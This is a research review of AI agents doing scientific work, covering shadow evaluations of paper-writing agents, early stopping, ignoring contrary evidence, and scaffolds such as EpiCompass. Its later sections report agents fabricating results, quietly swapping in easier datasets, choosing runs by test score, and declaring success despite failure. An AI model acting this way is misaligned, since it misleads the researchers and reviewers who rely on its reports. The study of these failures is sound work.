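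The agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an external tool, recommended accepting all four drafts it received. Both agents cited this in their final reports, even though their own reviewers had rejected the work every time.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, but they cannot tell whether these reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. The TabPFN agent also received ten scores of 4 out of 10 in a row, so it could not tell from the scores which revisions had helped. A person might have taken the lack of progress as a reason to start again, but an agent that works through a list of comments could easily treat each new review as another list.

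### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their computing environments, obtained outside reviews through the web and email, and produced complete papers. The only technical fault the team had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the runs, 12 of the paper's coauthors predicted the outcome, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

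The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also saw some significance in the Personas agent's finding that a model can learn the style of a misbehaving AI without misbehaving more widely.

The team read the agents' code and the raw logs of their model calls, and found no significant reward hacking, meaning here hiding or misrepresenting results to make the paper look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Although the agents failed to solve the problem, they dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible score but called its honesty "commendable" in the same review.

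The agents were less careful with instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The TabPFN agent never used its paid credit for refine.ink, the best review tool available to it. The main text of the Personas paper had no charts of its results, while the human-written paper had 15 figures.

### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether OpenClaw was the cause, the team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. If the agent stopped with money and time left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the draft and then sent the agent back to work.

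This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began larger tests of one solution, and it had a few hundred dollars left for writing. The tests were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent did find and use a dataset with a real change of population, whereas the first TabPFN agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

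A scaffold can therefore stop an agent from quitting early, but that alone did not improve the research. The comparison also suggests that unspent credit was a symptom of poor planning, since an agent that used all its credit planned no better. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the original authors for this run, so the verdict on it is their own.

### Early stopping on tasks with a score

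Other researchers have found similar behaviour on tasks that a program can score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five such tasks from papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences. It kept each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods (the existing methods to beat) but removed the paper's new method. An agent had to invent and test its own method with one GPU and at most 24 hours, and could run the scoring program at any time. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting.

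An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted each task three times and beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, counting any valid result as completion. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues list five recurring causes of failure: impatience, poor time management, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, trouble running experiments in parallel, and the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

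The one successful run beat the human authors' solution on a task about explaining predictions made from time-series data. GPT-5 could therefore do work at this level but rarely did. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and their usual results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, likewise found that the agents did not consistently reproduce their strongest behaviour.

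A program did the scoring, so opinions of machine-written papers could not have affected these results. The agents also got clear feedback when they were doing worse than the baseline, so a lack of feedback does not explain why they stopped. But the tasks do not test whether an agent can recognise a poor research question, because the question and the measure of success were fixed.

*AutoLab* (2026) tested agents on research and engineering tasks that take hours, and found that the best predictor of success was whether an agent kept testing and editing its solution. Claude Opus 4.6 worked steadily through long runs and led by a wide margin, while most of the other models stopped early or used up their budgets without submitting anything. Kirgis and colleagues note that on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped before its time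 was up.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

With only two questions, bad luck could explain part of the result. An agent that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The pilots and the GPT-5.6 Sol run are further evidence that the pattern is stable, but they used the same two questions. The original research took months and used far more GPU time, and nobody has tested what a capable researcher could do with either question in six days.

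Africa's review shows some sign of the bias that non-blind grading can produce. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This view may have affected his score. However, the main faults he found are specific enough for others to check, and the agents' own reviewers, which had not seen the human papers, found many of the same ones. A less involved grader might have given the Personas paper a 3, but it seems unlikely that either paper would be accepted.

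A conflict between the OpenClaw scaffold and Anthropic's reasoning models crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and each reset lost part of the agent's working memory. The team doubts that this mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor despite the difference in crashes. That is weak evidence, since the runs were on different questions, and lost memory could well explain some of the forgotten instructions. The GPT-5.6 Sol run is better evidence, because it had similar failures without OpenClaw. An agent on OpenClaw had also built and released an iPhone app in an earlier experiment, so the scaffold can support long projects.

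A better scaffold might still help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, reports an outside expert's view that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems. Of the 12 coauthors surveyed before the runs, three thought a stronger scaffold could fix the problem if the system failed to do even moderately well, and eight thought it might. The team had tried to improve its own scaffold by giving the pilot logs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the basic problems. *Beyond Final Scores* found that scaffolds mainly help models use the abilities they already have more reliably, so a better scaffold could help an agent that sometimes backtracks well but would help less if the agent never does.

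The instructions may have encouraged the negative papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, so the obvious way to finish for an agent whose ideas had all failed was to report a negative result. This explains well why the TabPFN agent wrote a negative paper, but it doesn't explain well why the agent decided to do so with more than 100 hours left to look for something better.

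The team's own views could also have affected which questions they chose and which failures they noticed in the logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges that two of the team's leaders are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that some of the core team think this unlikely. The team recruited coauthors who disagreed with them and recorded everyone's predictions beforehand. The coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the result did not greatly surprise them. The team also published its materials, except for the detailed logs and the agent's paper from one of the two runs, because the human paper behind that run was still unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet check it fully.

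### Disagreement about the cause

The coauthors agree on what the agents did but not on why. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agent gets stuck in a view and fails to take in evidence against it. These explanations suggest different remedies. A new copy of the agent without its history should come up with something different if that history caused the lock-in, but it will repeat the old ideas if the base model has no better ones.

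Kirgis and colleagues did not run that test, and other evidence is mixed. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that on long, automatically scored tasks, several short sessions can achieve more than one long session with the same total budget. This fits the idea that a long history hinders agents. But in one of its runs, on speeding up GPU code, agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, even after prompts to continue and restarts. Tang and Yang found that a model's ideas on a topic tend to be alike, which also suggests that an agent would often return to a similar approach after a restart.

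A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could start several new agents at the point where the TabPFN agent gave up on its sixth approach, give half of them the record of the failures and the other half only the original question, and compare what each group tried next.

### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) is the closest later test. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents were given these conditions and attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit.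 If an agent stopped before it judged its work complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition. This is a very strict standard, since one missing file is enough to fail, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. Less strict measures show large differences between models:

| Agent's base model | Share of research conditions met | Submissions meeting at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
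|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 4 of 15 |

Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, did much worse than the newest models in this table, so those evaluations probably understate what agents could do by the autumn of 2026. However, GPT-6 Astra also graded the work in the table and may have favoured its own. The tasks were also easier in one respect, because a scientist had already chosen the direction and defined success.

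Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that poor backtracking was still common, occurring in 34 of them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse than it on the full dataset and on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. This resembles the TabPFN run, but Lee and colleagues use a broader definition of insufficient backtracking than Kirgis and colleagues do. It includes any case in which an agent noticed an unmet requirement and reported it without fixing it, which can be a reasonable decision after a serious effort.

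The figure of 34 in 64 may also not describe the newest models. Lee and colleagues say their sample covered all nine agents, but they drew it from 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce. Their original list of agents also has only seven names and does not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

How long a given agent spent on a task had almost no relation to how many of the conditions it met. Harder tasks probably take longer and go worse, which could hide a real benefit from extra time. Continued effort did predict success in *AutoLab*, where a program could score each new version, so an agent could tell whether another hour of work had improved the result. Agents writing a follow-up paper had a list of conditions but had to judge for themselves whether they had met them, and in 58 of the 64 records they judged too leniently.

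## Whether AI scientists change their minds when evidence goes against them

Whether an agent is persevering or being obstinate depends on how it responds to evidence, not on how long it spends on a problem. In one laboratory task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown compound. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its proton NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms a molecule has in each kind of position. The simulation showed six hydrogens at a point in the spectrum where the real sample had three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

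A simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but that cannot explain the mismatch, because an isopropyl group always has six methyl hydrogens. The agent was obstinate in keeping the ester as its answer, when it could have persevered with the question by looking for another structure.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation, the agents mainly had to carry out a known procedure. Three required them to form and test hypotheses: identifying molecules from spectra, identifying metal ions in a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. In the eighth, they planned how to synthesise a molecule within a budget.

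To study the reasoning, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 written records of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. Claude then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no arrow led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis.

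Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records, and in 71% they never updated a hypothesis. In 26%, they revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it. In one record, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list.

These percentages are easy to misread. The 26% is a share of all records, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Nor is it a fault to keep a hypothesis that turns out to be right. The share of records with an unresolved contradiction is a better sign of obstinacy:

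| Share of records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models on most tasks, revised its hypotheses after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that stronger models know more and make fewer mistakes but reason in much the same way. The appendix text gives far lower revision rates, 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but only the table's figures are consistent with the overall 26%.

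The labelling rules probably make the 68% too high. Claude had to label every tool output as evidence, so even a message confirming that a file had been saved could count as ignored evidence. It was also told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it read each record in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss arrows between distant steps. This may be why agents appeared to ignore evidence more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that depended on hypotheses (60%). Human experts agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels in 25 sampled records, but they seem to have checked only the steps and arrows that Claude had marked, which would not reveal missing ones.

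The study also tested only older models, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025, and each agent could make only 20 to 40 model calls per task. A more basic problem is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. An agent could use evidence without mentioning it, or mention evidence that had no effect on its answer.

### Changing the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) avoided this problem by editing the data and checking whether the agents' answers changed. They used 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For each question, they prepared one version of the data that supported the usual answer, one with the evidence removed, and one that supported a different answer. To make the last version, they could, for instance, move a gene's activity from one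 cell type to another.

Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were right 95% of the time with the original data. When the data pointed to a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. They also answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data, which suggests they often relied on what they had learned in training.

Zhang and Li tested this explanation by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently do the analysis, but seem to have fallen back on familiar answers when they recognized the gene names.

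Keeping a familiar answer can be reasonable. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, sets out the standard rule for weighing new data against earlier knowledge, which in its simplest form is:

odds after the data = odds before the data × how many times likelier the data are under one explanation than under the other

Keeping the familiar answer can be reasonable when earlier research strongly supports it. If that research makes the familiar answer 100 times as likely as its rival, and the new data are 20 times as likely if the rival is true, the familiar answer is still five times as likely. A careful scientist would then suspect an error in the dataset but would also report the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Even when the altered result was biologically unremarkable, agents followed the evidence only slightly more often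 (67%).

When the evidence was missing, the agents reported this in 35% of runs. In 84% of the runs where they reported it, they still gave the original answer, partly because the questions required them to choose an answer. When the option "the provided data are insufficient" was added, agents in the Claude Code scaffold received less than half as much credit for answers the data no longer supported.

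Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, also found that agents can notice a problem without acting on it. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 life-science tasks. The agents lost marks for recognising a limitation but leaving it out of their conclusions. They also lost marks for rejecting sound data, so making agents quicker to doubt would not be enough.

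### A general claim that the data contradict

An agent can also gather good evidence and then defend an explanation that conflicts with it. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using the arrival times of the light they produce. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's method worked under at least some conditions but its explanation was wrong.

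In one of these runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that light from electrons is more spread out in time than light from muons at every distance it had tested. Its own measurements of the spread, in nanoseconds, were:

| Distance from the detector | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.68 | 4.73 |
| 20 m | 9.10 | 10.25 |
| 25 m | 6.61 | 8.84 |

The claim holds only at 10 metres, and even that result may be due to chance, because the two particles had about the same spread at this distance when Eulig combined many runs. At 20 and 25 metres, the muons had the wider spread in the combined data too. The agent had also been instructed to look for this kind of problem, by naming one way each conclusion could fail at a different distance.

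Agents may reject someone else's claim more readily than their own. In five of the Opus 4.6 runs, Eulig included a false statement in the background material, and all five agents rejected it after seeing the data. One of them then argued that muons were best identified by the wide spread of their light, which it put at 10 to 15 nanoseconds, even though its own table listed 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

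Three Opus 4.6 agents correctly warned that their methods worked less well at greater distances but still gave a false explanation of why the methods worked at all. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats but kept their main approach.

Eulig classified all the runs alone and says they show only that this failure occurs, not how common it is. As a simple check, he proposes working out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then comparing that prediction with a simulation. This exposes the error in four of the seven cases. Detecting it in the other three requires someone who already knows a better way to measure the difference, and in new research there may be no such person.

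### Worlds with invented laws

Agents can learn rules that conflict with their training. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a system called Albert and gave it five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws and a few instruments for experiments. One part of the system proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal relationship in another world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three laws.

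The models could not have found these laws by recalling a textbook, so the results are good evidence that they can learn from experiments. The results are weaker evidence that the models drop ideas that fail, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong laws. An agent could therefore submit a law that its experiments had disproved and still get full marks.

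Chauhan's test used smaller changes to familiar physics, which makes it easier to see when an old belief keeps an agent from accepting the evidence. In one simulated world, gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.3 instead of the usual 2. A Claude Code agent noticed that the orbits slowly rotated, which the usual law does not allow, and recovered the new law. In another world, air resistance grew with speed raised to the power 1.6. An agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but reported ordinary resistance proportional to speed because that was simpler.

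The simpler law predicted the test data well enough to pass, so passing did not show that the agent had found the right law. Across all runs with altered laws, agents found the correct gravity law in four of five attempts and the correct resistance law in one of five. Chauhan had completed only 22 of 60 planned runs, two of them with normal physics, so the study cannot yet show that familiarity caused the errors.

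### Whether a better scaffold helps

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix poor scientific reasoning and that developers will probably have to change how they train base models. Their main evidence is a statistical analysis that predicts how often agents succeed from the task, the scaffold, the detail of the tool descriptions, and each model's scores on separate tests of knowledge and reasoning in every domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the analysis explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

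The size of such a share depends on how much the options differ. The three base models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds ran the same basic loop and differed only in output format. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and actions as one stream of text, while in tool calling it returns actions in a fixed format. Neither scaffold makes the model compare hypotheses or reconsider one after a failed test, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds that do.

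Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B built model surfaces for catalysis every time with tool calling and never with ReAct. On the simplest synthesis-planning tasks, its success rate was 78% with tool calling and 5% with ReAct. Formatting errors are a likely cause, since 41% of the model's records contained malformed responses. The statistical analysis could not capture these differences well because it assumed that a scaffold has the same effect on every base model.

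Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents a head start on tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Some agents began with the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run, and others began with all but the last one or two. The software reran the copied actions, so the agent continued from a real intermediate state.

Giving agents one or two successful steps was enough to improve their results when they trained property-prediction models. When they identified molecules and ions, early steps did not help, and success rose only when they received nearly the whole solution. That solution already contained most of the reasoning, so the improvement does not show that the agents had learned to reason better.

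Giving agents steps from failed runs is a better test of obstinacy. When agents were given nearly all the steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in identifying molecules or ions but stayed at 40% or above in property prediction. The agents seem to have had trouble abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning. In the ion task, however, the repeated experiments also used up some of a limited sample, which may have made recovery harder.

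*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold designed to make agents revise their beliefs openly. The agent records each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis further, it must set that hypothesis aside and give a reason.

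Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about why a computer model of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. It then tried a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18, before moving on to a different explanation. The agent persevered with the question while dropping answers that failed.

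The agent using the protocol regularly made explicit belief updates, while an ordinary planning agent made none in three runs. This difference is less impressive than it first appears, because the protocol records an update whenever new evidence changes a probability, and the planning agent had no such tool and no instruction to state its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare how accurate the two agents' conclusions were.

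The agent itself also chose the probabilities and decided whether its evidence was trustworthy. Every hypothesis it initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their high ratings, or that the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Recording every belief lets a human reader see this problem but does not solve it.

The protocol's results do not contradict those of Ríos-García and colleagues, who measured whether scaffolds affect success. Takahara and Mizoguchi showed that a scaffold can change how an agent records and organises its reasoning. The base model still mattered. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or set it aside, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% unresolved. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

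EpiCompass, a scaffold from November 2026, more directly challenges the claim that scaffolds matter little. It keeps a tree of hypotheses, checks each one against all the evidence after every experiment, and uses unresolved conflicts to suggest new ideas. The agent must review the whole tree before submitting an answer. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared EpiCompass with three other scaffolds, including ReAct, using the same base models and the same limits on experiments.

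EpiCompass did better on all three sets of discovery tasks and with all three base models. Its largest relative gains in accuracy over the best competing scaffold were 21% on tasks about enzyme reactions and 19.9% on tasks with altered physical laws. A relative gain of 20% would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. EpiCompass also reduced how often agents failed to revise a belief. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the limit on experiments did not stop EpiCompass from using more model calls to review its hypotheses. *EvoSCM* (2026) reports similar success in three scientific domains with another scaffold that keeps an explicit, revisable model of the agent's beliefs.

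Simpler instructions have had mixed results. When Eulig required agents to plan their analysis and then challenge their own conclusions, wrong explanations from Opus 4.6 fell from three in five runs to none. But four of the five agents stopped using arrival times as their main method, even though the question was about them. Both Gemini models still gave wrong explanations under the same instructions. In a separate materials-design test, ARIA found that letting agents write code and remember strategies between runs brought surprisingly little benefit, though neither feature makes an agent reconsider its beliefs.

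Failure to revise a hypothesis is only one reason these systems fail. Before building EpiCompass, Yu and colleagues examined failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in ReAct. In about a quarter of the failures they categorised, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. In the rest, it explored too few ideas, made technical mistakes, or made claims its data did not support, including some based on invented results.

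## Fabricated results, easier substitutes and selective reporting

An agent that cannot solve a hard problem can still write a paper in which the problem looks solved. Suppose its task is to find a method that classifies at least 80% of a set of medical images correctly, and its best method reaches 74%. It could mislead its readers in four ways:

- It could invent a result, by writing 83% without having run any experiment that produced that number. This is fabrication.
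- It could quietly solve an easier problem, by testing the method on the clearest images and reporting the 83% it gets there.
- It could report only favourable runs, by repeating the experiment until one run happens to pass 80% and leaving out the rest.
- It could declare success despite failure, by printing the 74% and writing that the method meets its goal.

Faking in this broad sense does not require an intention to deceive, because an agent may have lost track of which run produced which number. An agent honestly reporting a negative result would give the 74%, describe what it tried and, if possible, explain why those attempts fell short.

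Of the four projects that Trehan and Chopra ran, the one that succeeded produced a negative result. The agents had guessed that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) would make the model's answers inconsistent, and that a program could detect jailbreaks by checking for this. The detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks and did worse than simpler methods. A revision agent then changed the project's aim from building the detector to explaining why it failed. Well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so their answers to a jailbreak look consistent. The paper reported all this, but people had to tone down the first draft, which overemphasized the positive findings.

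### Invented results

Early tests found a lot of fabrication. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. This figure comes from only ten of the benchmark's 201 tasks, all carried out by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to over 90%. The count also seems to combine numbers that no experiment produced with numbers from real code run on stand-in data. The second kind is closer to solving an easier problem than to fabrication.

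According to the logs, when the code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when it had been instructed not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, caught implausible results, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. A language model that could also read the code found more cases.

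Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the 2024 version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Five of its 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors, and the program wrote no papers about them. Of the seven papers it did write, four contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. Some of these errors may be copying mistakes, and the test covered only one small dataset in one field.

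The program also did little to improve an experiment after its first attempt. Its first round of edits added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character template, and its fifth added 21.

### Easier problems in place of hard ones

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used controlled tests to look for four faults in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that could not have been in either base model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

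The first test was about the choice of benchmarks. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 with meaningless names. It could also see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random, so its choices were careless rather than self-serving. The AI Scientist preferred easy datasets. It took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when Luo and colleagues hid the previous scores. But it chose before running any experiments, so it could not have picked datasets because its own method did well on them.

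The second test looked for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither system had looked at them, but in 5 of its 20 runs The AI Scientist used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and it reported a perfect score in three of those runs. Agent Laboratory also changed the dataset in 2 of 20 runs, in one case to speed up training. Neither of its two papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist's papers also omitted it.

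Luo and colleagues' third test looked for misuse of metrics. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one would show a worse score. Neither system consistently chose the measure with the better score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure whenever the prompt listed it first, even when its score was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist reported something other than the two measures, such as its training loss, in 16 of 40 runs.

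Trehan and Chopra saw larger substitutions, which began when the planned method caused problems. Their agents drifted towards simpler methods in all three failed projects. One project was meant to combine a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, with a tree search that plans ahead, and to train the two together. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps. Claude Code treated the slow progress as an error to fix. It dropped the tree search, which was the point of the project, and implemented a faster standard method.

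Changing the plan may have been reasonable, because the computing service limited how long a job could run and an outside expert had warned that the method would be hard to build. The agent openly recorded the change in its log as a new strategy, and a separate evaluation agent pointed out that the project's name no longer described the method. The substitution would have been faking only if a paper had presented the simpler method as the original one. The agent still abandoned the original method too early, since slow training is not evidence that an idea is wrong.

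### Favourable runs

Researchers normally train methods on one part of their data, choose between them using a second part (the validation data), and use a third part (the test data) only once, to measure how well the chosen method works. In their fourth test, Luo and colleagues examined whether the systems follow this rule. They took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data, and had each system choose the most promising one. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score.

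| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores changed which experiments the two systems chose, so both relied on the scores. With the scores reversed, The AI Scientist chose the worst experiment about half the time. Choosing by test score makes results look better than they are. Suppose five methods each classify 70% of cases correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 cases, the luckiest of the five will score roughly 71.7% on average, and a paper that reports only that method will overstate its accuracy.

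Much of the problem here comes from the scaffold, which shows the test scores to the model that makes the choice. A developer could hide the scores without changing the base model.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, re-ran the code behind 12 papers by the 2025 version of The AI Scientist and found that seven reported the wrong score. In four of those, the program had submitted the code from one experiment and the score from another. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The team describes this as cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a lower score than its code achieved, so muddled records probably played a part.

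A system's stopping rule can also lead to selective reporting. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a program that starts from a published paper, experiments until it achieves an improvement, then writes it up. If a change has no real effect and each attempt has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts preceded the one in the paper. The developers also reported the risks they encountered while building the system. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, risk reports published alongside a system are an important source of evidence about how AI scientists fail.

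### Success declared despite failure

In another of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, the agent had to compare a new way of training world models with an established one called Dreamer. It rebuilt Dreamer but mistakenly fed it rewards of zero, so part of the program had nothing to learn from. The rebuilt version performed about 95% below its published level. The agent still reported that it had validated its hypothesis, because the new method matched this broken baseline.

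A later evaluation rejected the experiment as invalid, but other evaluations accepted reports of success that the data did not support. Trehan and Chopra attribute these errors to evaluation agents that read the experimenting agent's summary and did not check the raw logs.

The papers that Beel and colleagues examined have similar faults. One compared the standard method of estimating a model's accuracy with an alternative that needs less computation. The program never re-ran the standard method and tested only one of the four settings it had planned. The paper still reported that the alternative performed better, which that method's design makes impossible. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious problems.

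These errors are easier to catch than invented data because the paper itself often contains the evidence against the claim. Meng and colleagues mention a paper in which the claimed delay was below one millisecond but the table listed 7.9.

### The paper alone and the full record

Most faking leaves no trace in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much a project's logs and code help with detection. For each of their four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify those projects, first from the paper alone and then from the paper with the logs and code.

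| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly accused | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did no better than guessing. Adding the logs and code improved detection of every fault, especially data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. But neither system had leaked data without intervention, so the researchers planted those examples by hand, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

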